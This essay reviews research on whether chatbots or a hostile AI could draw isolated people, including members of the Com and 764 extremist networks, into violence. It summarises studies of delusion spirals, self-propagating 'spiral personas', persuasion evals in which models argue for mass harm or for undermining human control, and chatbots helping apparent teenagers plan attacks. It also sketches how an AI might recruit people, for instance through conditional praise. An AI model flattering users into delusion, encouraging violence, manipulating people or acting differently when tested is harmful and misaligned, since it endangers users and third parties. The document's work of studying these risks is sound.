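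Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to measure who influences whom. They used 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labeled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, and the researchers then fitted a statistical model to the sequence of labels. In simplified form, the chance p that the next message endorses a delusion is given by:

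ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + influence of the speaker's own past messages + influence of the other party's past messages

Each delusional message has an influence that fades exponentially. If more delusional messages arrive before it has faded, their effects add up.

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. This effect started at 5.68 on the model's scale and lost half its strength in 0.46 of a turn, while the chatbot's effect on the user started at 1.25 and took 0.81 of a turn to halve. Over whole conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself mattered most. On average it added 1.09 to the log-odds of another delusional message, which roughly triples the odds. The chatbot's effect on the user added 0.38, which multiplies the odds by about one and a half. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user pushes it.

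A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data significantly worse. The researchers acknowledge that this is evidence of a feedback loop but not proof. If lack of sleep made a user more delusional, his messages and the chatbot's might both become more delusional, in an order that made it look as if the chatbot had influenced him. An experiment could settle the question, but it would mean deliberately encouraging people's delusions.

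People with unstable beliefs are hard for a human recruiter to keep because they may drop a new aim within weeks. The flywheel could help with this, since a chatbot that repeats its own claims every day might keep them committed. However, the influences in this study fade within a few messages unless new messages renew them, so the person would have to keep coming back.

### What the chat logs contain

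Moore and colleagues describe what seem to be the same logs more fully. Their 19 participants had reported psychological harm, and many came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. They drew up 28 categories of message and had a language model apply them. It agreed with the human majority on 78 percent of a sample of 560 judgments.

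The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70 percent of their messages and claimed or implied sentience in 21 percent. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours may have been more likely to become affectionate.

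The researchers checked by hand every message flagged as expressing violent thoughts about others and confirmed 82. The chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7 percent of these cases and encouraged it in a third. The paper gives 17 percent for encouragement at one point, which may be a mistake, since it nearly matches the figure for discouragement. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help 56 percent of the time. OpenAI and other developers may have put more work into responses to suicide than into responses to threats against others, but 82 messages from so few people are a weak basis for comparing the two.

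One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and then take revenge if he still wanted to. This is mainly reinforcement, since the wish to kill was his own, but the chatbot also gave him some direction by suggesting what to do first, even though that step would delay violence.

A larger but less detailed source is a set of 185 reports of harm submitted to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the affected users and half from relatives, partners and friends. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) found delusional beliefs in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Four reports described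 a death by suicide and five described harm to others, a category on which the raters often disagreed.

These studies can't show how common spirals are, because all of them started from people who had come forward about harm. They also aren't independent, since the Human Line Project supplied the reports and many of the logs. Most of the dated harms began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, and the memory feature arrived the same month. Newer models may behave better or worse.

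To estimate how often this happens, we need a sample of conversations that weren't chosen because they led to harm. Sharma and colleagues used software to analyze 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them individually. They found severe "reality distortion potential", such as the chatbot confirming a delusion or fabricating information, in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Confirming what users already believed was much more common than inventing something false.

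The researchers also looked for signs that the chatbot had changed what people believed or did. In 0.048 percent of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 percent, or about one in 5,600, a user seemed to have acted against their own values after leaving the decision to the chatbot. These users typically asked what to say to a lover or relative, sent the chatbot's words, and regretted it. Both rates are probably too low, because many people who regret something never tell the chatbot.

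Chatbots choose what some people do, usually because those people ask them to. Some users went further and called Claude "Master" or asked its permission for everyday decisions. But sending a text message is very different from attacking someone. The researchers also excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so their study can't show whether people who want to do harm are as willing to take instructions.

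*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) cites OpenAI's published estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week in 2025. The article notes that "AI psychosis" isn't a recognized diagnosis. The estimate doesn't separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already ill and happened to use it.

### Spiral personas

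Some of the evidence that chatbots can give users direction involves no violence. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes chatbot personas that persuaded their users to help spread them. A persona is a stable character that a chatbot takes on in long conversations and that the user treats as a person. Lopez calls these "spiral personas" because they write constantly about spirals, recursion and awakening.

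Lopez looked through what may have been thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and pieced together a typical history. In April 2025 a user reports that his ChatGPT has "awakened". In May he introduces the chatbot online, often with a manifesto it wrote. By June he has a project with it, and by July it is writing almost everything he posts. There was almost nothing like this before January 2025. Lopez suspects that an update to GPT-4o in late March caused the surge.

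The projects included "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that preserve a particular persona so it can continue in another conversation or on another company's model. Users posted both, founded forums, and campaigned for AI rights. Some said they wanted their texts to end up in the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on a newer model, and about half produced the intended kind of persona.

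Moore and colleagues provide some support from private logs. One user in the logs asked for a ritual message that would preserve his chatbot's personality, then pasted it into many conversations and revised it as he went. The message is very close to what Lopez calls a spore.

In Lopez's argument, "parasitic" personas can spread without anyone designing them and without the model wanting anything, much as biological parasites usually have no intentions toward their hosts. Suppose a thousand chatbots produce a thousand odd personas, and ten of them happen to ask their users to post a prompt online. Those ten will reach new users and the others won't, so after a few rounds most of the surviving personas will be ones that ask to be spread.

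This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Lopez collected accounts that fitted a pattern, so we can't tell from the essay how many users talked to similar personas and posted nothing. Few full transcripts were available, so it is hard to tell whether the persona or the user first suggested a project. Lopez notes that personas opposed to "spiralism" seem only to mirror their users, and the same could be true of many that promote it. People who enjoy mysticism may have found a hobby and a community, and used the chatbot to write their posts.

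Lopez also goes beyond the argument from selection, suggesting that the personas genuinely care about the Spiral because they write about it so much to each other. This doesn't follow, because the work of Mehta and colleagues would lead us to expect a model that has fallen into a theme to keep producing it whether or not it cares about anything.

Still, many of these users knowingly did unpaid work for an AI, in public and under its name. Lopez found that most were not psychotic and that many cases were fairly harmless. Some personas wrote plans for replacing civilization, which Lopez calls "very silly". The work was easy, legal and often pleasant, so it is poor evidence of what the same people would do if a persona asked them to commit a crime.

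### Do these users resemble members of the Com?

The chatbot users in the reports that Morrin and colleagues studied had loneliness in common with the teenagers who carried out the Swedish stabbings. Companionship was the users' most common reason for using a chatbot, and more than half of the reports described social isolation. The teenagers wanted somewhere to belong.

In other respects the two groups look different. The median age in the harm reports is 35, and only 13 of the 185 people were under 18. The median age at arrest in Argentino's data on the Com is 19. Where the reports gave a gender, 69 percent of the users were male, compared with about 95 percent of those arrested. Lopez found that users whose chatbots took on spiral personas included grandmothers, teenage boys, homeless people and successful developers, and thought drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were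 the best predictors.

People in spirals also want different things from members of the Com. A spiral gives a person private meaning, such as the belief that he has made a discovery or that someone extraordinary loves him, whereas the Com gives its members public standing. Some of Lopez's users sought an audience, but they wanted converts for the persona and gained no rank by hurting anyone. People in spirals mostly want to rescue, discover or reveal something. When they think of violence, it is often to protect or avenge the AI.

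The difference could matter to a hostile AI. A member of the Com seeking clout needs an audience, but a man who believed he was saving his wife might be content if she were the only one who knew. More than half of the delusions that Morrin and colleagues identified were grandiose, so a chatbot can apparently make some people feel important without any human audience. But recruiting a person in a spiral has drawbacks too, because he may be unwell, his family may intervene, and he may tell everyone what he thinks he has discovered.

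The samples exaggerate the contrast to some extent, because a teenager who extorts children is unlikely to report his chatbot to a support group. The two groups could therefore overlap more than these studies suggest, particularly among boys who are isolated, suicidal and fascinated by violence.

There is no public case of a member of the Com, or of anyone the FBI classes as a nihilistic violent extremist, taking direction from a chatbot. The nearest case is the bombing of the fertility clinic in Palm Springs. According to federal court papers, the bomber had asked an AI chat program about explosives, which would be help with a plan he already had. Police routinely search the devices of people they arrest, and prosecutors would have good reason to mention a chatbot that had told a defendant to commit a crime, so the lack of a public case is some evidence that such cases are rare. The evidence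 is weaker for minors, because courts often seal their files.

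## Experiments on AI persuasion and violence

In an experiment, researchers decide who talks to an AI and what instructions it gets, then compare the results. This lets them estimate what people would have done without the chatbot, which they can't learn from logs of real conversations. Nobody has tested whether an AI can talk a person into violence, since that would be unethical, but researchers have tested parts of the process.

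To argue someone into violence, an AI has to try, the person has to change his mind, and he then has to act on his new belief. There is good evidence about whether models will try and whether they can change minds, though the human experiments tested beliefs that had little to do with violence. There is almost no experimental evidence about whether people then act.

### Will a model argue for violence when told to?

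*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), which measures how often AI models try to persuade, whether or not they would succeed. One model is instructed to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing. A third reads the persuader's message and judges whether it tries to persuade. The test has 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions to acts that almost everyone condemns, such as mass murder and torture.

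OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 statements in the most harmful category, but it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. OpenAI had apparently trained it to refuse requests for help with a crime but not requests to persuade someone else to commit one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus tried in around 30 percent of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always declined. Human raters agreed with the judging model on 84 percent of a sample of messages, so its errors are unlikely to explain such large differences.

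A second round of tests, reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), gave more extreme results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the most harmful acts, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so almost every time. Gemini's rate fell to 75 percent when the researchers removed two sentences from the instruction, one saying that this was a research study and one urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate was also lower when the model reasoned more before answering, at about 90 percent on the low reasoning setting and 25 percent on the high one.

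Newer models have since replaced all of these. We can't easily guess how the newer ones would do, because the rates for Google's Pro models had gone up and down over the previous year with no clear trend. But the low rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can prevent most of this behavior.

APE measures whether a model obeys a person who asks for propaganda, so it is most relevant to misuse by human extremists. A hostile AI would persuade people for its own reasons, without waiting for an instruction. It might also refuse during a test and behave differently elsewhere. In the category closest to our question, most of the models in 2025 argued for undermining human control over AI whenever they were told to. In the 2026 tests, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 percent of the time on this subject and on conspiracy theories. Kowal and colleagues caution that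 following an explicit instruction is different from secretly building a user's trust over time.

### Chatbots and the thirteen-year-old testers

A better-known test measured assistance rather than persuasion. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, ran it with CNN and published the results in *Killer Apps* (2026). Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked ten popular chatbots for help with violent attacks. According to the Taipei Times, eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI.

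ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity assisted in 100 percent of responses and Meta AI in 97 percent, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76 percent. Meta told reporters it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem.

Nearly all of this was help with a plan the tester had brought to the conversation. Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, went further and encouraged violence in seven cases. In one, it suggested that the tester assault a politician he disliked. Because the tester had supplied the dislike, this was closer to reinforcement than to an idea that originated with the chatbot.

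The test ran in November and December 2025 and used 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Gizmodo called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigor. The companies have since replaced the models behind these chatbots, so the percentages apply to older versions. The results also don't show how much more the answers would have helped an attacker than an ordinary web search. The test is still good evidence that, at the end of 2025, several large companies hadn't stopped their chatbots from helping an apparent child plan an attack.

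Companion apps may carry a different risk, since companies design them to be affectionate and supportive. In *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines*, simulated users with seven ideological profiles talked to three types of companion on the platform Ourdream AI. In 28 percent of the interactions, the user reached the stage of explicit violence without the companion actively discouraging it. The companions reinforced accelerationist and Islamist users the most, and most often calmed down incels and other far-right users. The study tested only one platform, and a companion that changed the subject might count as failing to discourage violence. All seven profiles had an ideology, so the study didn't test how companions respond to users without one.

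### Can an AI change what people believe?

The evidence here comes from real people, and some of the trials are very large. The most encouraging is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in a three-round conversation with some participants and discussed an unrelated topic with the others. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average in the first group compared with the second, and the effect was just as large two months later.

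The same technique can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In a 2026 study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, about 2,700 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The model raised belief when it argued for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against it. So the success of the earlier experiment doesn't mean that AI persuasion naturally favors the truth.

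Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest trial, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with one of 19 models about political issues. The most persuasive setup moved people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For the conversations the researchers followed up, between a third and a half of the effect remained a month later.

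Opinions about well-known candidates were harder to move. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had a model argue for Kamala Harris, and it shifted likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found effects closer to 10 points. The US effect was presumably smaller because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump and Harris.

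Personal information can also make a model more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive side about 64 percent of the time, excluding ties. People tell companion chatbots far more about themselves than these basic facts.

An AI could probably use these abilities on some violent extremists. A neo-Nazi may want to kill because he believes that a secret group is plotting to replace white people, and a model could argue for or against that claim much as it did for other conspiracy theories. Kowal and colleagues reason that if models can persuade people about subjects such as vaccination and voting, they may sometimes be able to do so about extreme subjects. This seems right, but it gives no estimate of how often a model would succeed. The participants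 in these trials were mostly ordinary adults who moved a slider to report their views after a short conversation, and persuading someone to kill is very different from changing his view of a tax.

There is little direct evidence that newer models are more dangerous in this respect. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's tests found that Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people more than earlier models did. The odds that someone changed their mind roughly doubled on average, but the margins of error were too wide for Google to confirm an increase.

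### When one model radicalizes another

Researchers can test more extreme persuasion if no people take part. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a very small model by current standards, play both the persuader and the person being persuaded. They created 3,309 personas from real respondents' answers to a US survey, including their age, religion and politics.

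In each simulation, the persuader first identified a belief that mattered to the persona (for example, that retirement improves people's lives). The persona picked a belief it considered unimportant (for example, that mountains are more inspiring than beaches). The persuader spent 30 turns trying to make one of these beliefs more extreme. Every five turns, the researchers asked the persona how important the belief was, how it felt about people who disagreed, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violent protest or go to war over the belief.

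In a control conversation, the two discussed the same belief neutrally. For each measure, the researchers calculated:

Δ = (important belief with persuasion − important belief in the control) − (unimportant belief with persuasion − unimportant belief in the control)

Suppose, using invented scores on a five-point scale, that the important belief ends at 4.8 with persuasion and 4.3 without it, and the unimportant belief ends at 2.6 with persuasion and 2.3 without it. Persuasion raised the first score by 0.5 and the second by 0.3, so Δ is 0.2. A positive Δ means that strengthening an existing belief worked better than promoting a new one.

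Δ was positive on every measure, although promoting an unimportant belief also had some effect. The shift also spread from the important belief to a related one, which Seckin and colleagues take as evidence that the personas had connected beliefs and weren't just giving higher and higher numbers. The researchers compared seven tactics, including flattery and criticism of opponents, and none was best on every measure.

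A language model that says it would go to war over mountains and beaches has not acquired a conviction in any ordinary sense. Some personas replied that they were neutral AI systems with no money or feelings, and the results changed with the wording of the question about war. The positive gap at the start of the conversations also needs a different explanation from the one Seckin and colleagues give. They treat it as a sign that the personas already cared more about the important belief, but subtracting the controls should have removed that advantage.

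Two other open models gave broadly similar results, so the pattern isn't unique to Llama. It may apply to AI agents that act for people and communicate with one another. Seckin and colleagues state that the study isn't meant as evidence about human vulnerability, and we shouldn't use it that way. The pattern is consistent with the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whose chatbot praised a plan he already had, but this adds little because the simulation didn't involve anyone like him.

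### Does a changed belief become an act?

The most complete attempt to connect AI with violence is a theory. Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, divide radicalization into four stages:

- Exposure, in which recommendation systems show someone extreme material.
- Reinforcement, in which he sees more of it and fewer objections to it.
- Group integration, in which other members, bots or an AI companion give him a sense of belonging.
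- Violent action, which may need a further trigger, such as a personal crisis or a call to attack.

People can skip stages, go back or drop out. For each of the first three stages, Kunst and colleagues separate well-supported claims from conjecture. There is strong evidence that people online cluster with others who agree with them, that groups of like-minded people become more extreme, and that chatbots tend to affirm their users. It is plausible that swarms of AI accounts could create a false consensus, but this has not yet been tested directly. Nor has the idea that someone could bond with an AI as closely as with a violent group. Kunst and colleagues write that the psychological leap needed to follow a chatbot's violent suggestions or orders "remains to be understood".

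Even the evidence about recommendation systems is hard to interpret. In a leaked internal analysis from 2016, Facebook concluded that its own suggestions accounted for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups. Joining a group is an action rather than just an attitude, but some of these users would have found the groups anyway. In later experiments, switching off algorithmic feeds for three months made no significant difference to how polarized the average user was. Kunst and colleagues reply that violence is rare and involves a few vulnerable people, so an average can hide it.

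This reply applies to the persuasion trials too. If a hostile chatbot pushed one person in 100,000 to violence, we would expect less than one case even in a trial of 77,000 people. But people could explain away any finding of no effect this way, so the reply is a reason to study vulnerable people directly but is not evidence that the effect exists.

Kunst and colleagues also argue that AI companions remove some of what slows people down. A human accomplice may be frightened or have moral doubts, whereas a companion app can keep agreeing indefinitely. Kunst and colleagues do not claim that AI is the original source of the violence. Obaidi says in the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026) that AI "does not create radicalisation out of the blue". An article for GNET proposes five mechanisms by which long conversations with an AI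 might speed up radicalization, but its author accepts that the evidence doesn't prove a single causal pathway.

The framework covers only violence for ideological goals, so it leaves out the people in premise 1, who want destruction but have no cause. Parts of it could still apply to them. Kunst and colleagues discuss people's wish to matter and concern for their reputation, which might lead them to share extreme material to impress a group. These motives are similar to wanting clout. But most research on them comes from settings without AI, so the parts of the theory most relevant to the Com are among those that most need testing.

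### AI systems that look for recruits

In all the experiments so far, researchers set up the conversation between the person and the AI. An AI trying to recruit people would first have to find them, or they would have to find it.

Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who independently reviews Britain's terrorism laws, warned about "terrorist chatbots" after trying some himself. In a 2024 article in *The Daily Telegraph*, he described a Character.AI chatbot that presented itself as a leader of the Islamic State and tried to recruit him. He pointed out that only a human can commit a terrorism offense under British law, and that it may be hard to determine who is responsible for what a chatbot says. Hall had gone looking for such a chatbot, and his experience shows that one existed on a popular service, but not that it recruited anyone.

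In *When AI Agents Recruit* (2026), Kenneth Yeo, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, describes an "agentic proselytiser", an AI system that would search for people who seemed vulnerable, approach them under invented identities, and keep up a personal conversation with each of them. Human recruiters already do this, but each can manage only a limited number of relationships. In Yeo's account an extremist still sets the system's goal, whereas a hostile AI could set its own.

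This is also theoretical, and Yeo sees no evidence so far of organized use of chatbots for radicalization. The individual skills involved are less speculative. AI systems can plan tasks and use online tools, and Kunst and colleagues report that criminals already use language models to groom romance scam victims. But a scam victim believes he has found love or a good investment, and it would probably be harder to keep someone's trust while asking him to hurt a stranger.

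Yeo thinks first contact is the critical point, because an AI can't persuade someone it has no way to reach. He proposes that governments ban AI agents from contacting people uninvited, even for harmless purposes, and from running invented personas on the open web. Social media companies would link each account to a real person, and developers would stop their agents from opening accounts or impersonating people.

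A ban on unsolicited messages from AI agents could help even though a hostile AI wouldn't obey it. If honest businesses stopped sending such messages, any agent that still sent them would stand out. Identity checks would also make it more expensive to run thousands of false accounts. But legitimate businesses would lose a convenient tool, and identity checks would expose people who have good reasons to be anonymous, such as dissidents and abuse victims. An AI could also evade these measures by taking over other people's accounts, as hackers in the Com already do, or by paying a human to send the first message.

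The rule would also miss cases in which the person makes contact first. Chail created his own AI companion, and Hall started the conversation with the supposed Islamic State leader. The proposal is therefore better suited to a future AI recruiter than to the risks that ordinary chatbots have posed so far.

### Why belief is the wrong measure

Most of these experiments measure the wrong thing for people without a cause. The human trials measure whether someone agrees with a statement more than before, but members of the Com seem to care much more about attention and rank. The boy in Borås, for example, attacked a stranger to get into a group.

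We can learn little from a successful persuasion experiment about a boy who wants admission to a group. A model may be able to move the average person 16 points on a political issue by supplying facts, but the boy has no political claim for the facts to support. He might accept every argument the model made against violence and still want to be admitted.

We learn equally little when an AI fails to persuade people. A model might be unable to change anyone's mind about whether society deserves to survive, yet still be good at making a lonely person want its approval. A slider measuring his beliefs would show no change, even if he had begun to do what the model suggested. So for people like him, evidence about whether AI is persuasive should neither alarm nor reassure us much.

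The results may apply better to someone whose hatred is itself a belief. If he thinks all people are worthless, a chatbot could strengthen that view and make him more willing to act, though that alone wouldn't steer him toward a particular act.

Flattery, unlike rank, doesn't have to be earned. The chatbots in the logs and simulations often approve of whatever the user says, while people in the Com withhold approval until someone has acted. A chatbot that praised the Borås boy for slashing tires might have given him less reason to attack a person, because he would already have had the praise he wanted. An AI trying to steer him toward an attack would have to withhold praise, so tests for excessive flattery could miss it. None of the experiments described here compares unconditional approval with approval that has to be earned.

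### The experiment nobody can run

A direct test of whether a chatbot could draw people into violence would recruit isolated young people who say they want to hurt others. Researchers would randomly assign some to a chatbot that made its approval depend on violence, some to one that approved of them whatever they did, and some to no chatbot. They would then count the attacks in each group. No ethics committee should allow this, because the experiment could find an effect only if the researchers had caused someone to be hurt. Warning the participants wouldn't solve the problem, because their victims wouldn't have agreed to take part.

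Kunst and colleagues propose testing the general principle on ordinary political behavior first. For our purposes, it would be even better to avoid politics and study whether people carry out a harmless act that someone else chose. Adult volunteers would agree to talk to a chatbot for several weeks, knowing that it might suggest small tasks. At some point it would suggest one that the volunteer had no reason to do, such as walking to a particular bench and photographing it.

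The researchers would randomly assign volunteers to five groups. One would hear a good argument for the task, one would get praise only after doing it, one would get the same amount of praise whether or not they did it, one would rise in a ranking that other volunteers could see for doing it, and one would get a small payment for doing it. The researchers would record everyone's plans beforehand and check the photographs afterward, which would supply the before-and-after evidence that most real cases lack. They could also ask about beliefs to see whether people acted without changing their minds.

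Such a study would be affordable. If 10 percent of people did the task with no particular reward and 15 percent did it for praise, about 690 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting smaller differences would take more people, as would making the same comparison only among those who were especially lonely or especially keen on status.

The researchers could make later tasks more tedious or embarrassing, as long as the burden fell only on the volunteer, who could refuse at any time. This would show how quickly compliance fell as the tasks became more demanding. It wouldn't show how many people would hurt someone, because a person who walks a mile to photograph a bench for praise may refuse a task that has a victim. The volunteers would also be stable adults who trusted a university to keep them safe, while a teenager in the Com lacks that stability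 and protection.

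## Infighting, doxxing and informants

Premise 4 is that the usefulness of recruits from these networks to a hostile AI would outweigh the risk that they expose it. Nobody has seen such an AI, so we can only speculate about how useful they would be, but the risk of exposure is well documented. Members of the Com reveal each other's names, quarrel in public and keep recordings of their own crimes, which prosecutors then use against them.

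### How members expose one another

Doxxing means publishing someone's identity or private details to harm them. Members of the Com know each other mostly by aliases, so anyone who learns a member's real name can threaten to publish it, or can swat them by making a false emergency report that sends armed police to their address. According to the FBI, a perceived slight or membership in a rival group can be enough to provoke an attack. Some subgroups sell swatting as a service, so a member with a grudge can pay someone else to do it.

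Informing is harder to document because police protect their informants. If members of the group behind the Borås stabbing did report the boy for amusement, they gave up a recruit who had just done what they demanded.

People who use aliases also have trouble keeping the police out. Prosecutors said that in 2023 Michail Chkhikvishvili, a leader of Maniac Murder Cult, asked an undercover FBI employee to carry out bombings and arsons, according to the radio station AM 870 The Answer.

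A defense memorandum in *United States v. Ethan Phelan Melzer* (2023) describes a group of Order of Nine Angles followers with whom Melzer, a US soldier, plotted against his own unit. The group's leader posed online as a former paratrooper but was a 15-year-old boy living at home in Canada. The boy's supposed girlfriend, another main participant, was a government informant who kept urging the group to act, without success. Melzer's lawyers wanted a lenient sentence and so had a reason to make the plot look feeble, but at least two of the main participants were not who they said they were.

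The leaders of 764 know about this danger. *Blood, Betrayal, and Branding* analyzes leaked chats from three of the network's cells, in which members worry about infiltrators and journalists. Leaders demanded recorded crimes partly because they believed neither would commit them. One member said it had taken him a year to join. Even so, the leader known as Trippy warned that "content don't equal loyalty", meaning that someone could supply every recording the group asked for and still betray it.

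The analysis concludes that this structure makes 764 highly resistant to betrayal. But its evidence is leaked chats, some from Inferno, the circle that leaders reserved for people they trusted. The vetting didn't keep those conversations private, though we don't know who leaked them or how, and the leak may have come from a stolen account rather than a traitor.

Doxxing can also protect a network by frightening outsiders. FBI agents who spoke about 764 at a conference on preventing violence asked the news site CyberScoop not to name them, in case members doxxed them. If trained agents worry about this, a teenage victim has much more reason to stay silent.

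### The break between No Lives Matter and 764

No Lives Matter and 764 were allies until the spring of 2024, when No Lives Matter publicly broke with the older group over its Satanism, pedophilia and neglect of accelerationist doctrine. Clifford sees the split as a sign that No Lives Matter is serious about that doctrine.

The break didn't last, at least not for everyone. On September 13, 2024, a Telegram channel using both names released a joint manifesto, which the ADL has also described. *Nihilism and Misanthropy Unleashed* quotes the manifesto's stated goal of eliminating all life forms until "only 764 will remain" and argues that its writers really wanted attention. If the people who denounced 764 in the spring were working with it again by September, its Satanism and pedophilia can't have troubled them much.

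However, the people behind the September manifesto may have been a different faction. In one leaked chat, a leader called Ven talks about bringing back No Lives Matter and having "full ownership" of it. This sounds like a dispute between several people over who can use a name that already frightens the public. That would make the alliance weaker evidence about doctrine, but the dispute is good evidence of rivalry.

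The manifesto also listed five aliases. One belonged to the 14-year-old who stabbed a man in Hässelby on the day the manifesto appeared, and members in related chats openly credited him with the attack. Two others, Trippy and War, belonged to Prasan Nepal and Leonidas Varagiannis, whom police arrested in April 2025. The authorities had caught at least three of the five within eight months. Investigators may already have known about all three, so the list need not have led to any arrest. But the manifesto also advised readers on how to avoid leaving evidence, so whoever wrote it understood the risk and published the list anyway.

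### Recordings as proof of rank and as evidence

A recording proves to other members that an act took place, and according to Europol it often includes the extorter's alias, so members know whom to credit. The alias also helps investigators link the crime to an account, and the better known it is, the more people can help them connect it to a real name.

The person who made a recording soon loses control of it. Carolina Journal's *High Point man charged with operating international child exploitation network* describes collections called "Lorebooks", which members allegedly traded as currency, stored in encrypted archives and used in recruiting. A leader who keeps a follower's recording for blackmail is also keeping evidence of his own part in the crime, and encryption protects that evidence only until someone with access to the archive talks or loses a device.

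Kyle Spitze's reputation in the network became part of the case against him. On August 19, 2026, a federal judge sentenced Spitze, a 27-year-old from Tennessee, to 77 years in prison, the longest federal sentence so far for anyone associated with 764. According to ABC News' *'Most prolific' member of online extremist network 764 sentenced to 77 years* (2026), prosecutors said the amount of material he produced and distributed made him the most prolific member of 764 and of its offshoot Harm Nation. They also cited his claim online that he had groomed more than 2,600 victims. He may have inflated that number to impress people, but prosecutors said that two of his victims took their own lives.

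### How much have the police uncovered?

Europol's main effort against the Com is Project Compass, which began in January 2025 and involves 28 countries. In about its first year, police made 30 arrests, safeguarded four victims and identified up to 62, according to CyberScoop. They also identified 179 perpetrators "fully or partially", according to Europol's announcement, summarized in Infosecurity Magazine's *‘Project Compass’ Cracks Down on ‘The Com’*.

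It is unclear whether the 179 include the 30 people arrested. Hackread's *Project Compass Targets 764 Network as 30 Arrested and Victims Rescued* counts them separately. Police had arrested about one in six of the perpetrators they knew about if the 179 include those arrested, or about one in seven if they don't. Even if the "thousands" of members in the FBI's estimate were only 2,000, the 179 would be about 9 percent of them. National police forces have identified others, but this project alone has not identified most members.

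In June and July 2026, investigators from nine countries referred about 4,340 web addresses to online platforms for nihilistic extremist content. Europol's announcement doesn't give the number that the platforms removed. The number of people involved is also unclear, since one member could be responsible for hundreds of addresses. The referrals do suggest that little of the Com's output is secret. Its groups post propaganda on popular platforms to attract young people, so investigators can find it too.

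FBI case counts are an even rougher guide. ABC News reported that the bureau had more than 450 open cases tied to nihilistic violent extremism in August 2026. That was less than a third of the total its deputy director gave that November. Agents are unlikely to have opened so many cases in three months, so the two totals presumably cover different things.

### Long careers and new names

Prasan Nepal is the best example of a member who did not quickly give himself away. According to CyberScoop, he had been involved with 764 since it began in late 2020 and led it for almost four years until his arrest. He and Varagiannis controlled who could join and who could enter Inferno.

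On October 8, 2026, Nepal, then 21, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to sexually exploit a child. *Leader of 764 pleads guilty, faces up to 30 years in prison* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he admitted requiring prospective members to produce and share recordings of abuse and violence. He faces 15 to 30 years in prison and is expected to be sentenced in May 2027, according to *Leader of extremist '764' network pleads guilty to sexually exploiting children* (ABC News, 2026). Varagiannis is still in custody in Greece, awaiting trial.

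Nepal lasted this long even though he left a lot of evidence. *From Sexual Exploitation to Terror Tactics* draws on three years of chat records in which he describes assaults he intends to commit and encourages followers to record abuse. Other members quoted him and copied his phrases. So a person can be notorious inside the network for years before anyone arrests him. Someone outside has to see the evidence, connect the alias to a name and persuade a court to act, and any of these steps can take a long time. The indictment against Nepal and Varagiannis lists 22 more alleged co-conspirators by alias, possibly because prosecutors hadn't identified all of them.

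Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security company Unit 221B, told Kapko that every generation of copycats is arrested faster than the one before. Varagiannis fits this pattern, since police arrested him about a year and a half after he joined in late 2023. But the founder, Bradley Cadenhead, is an exception, because police arrested him within about a year after he set up the server.

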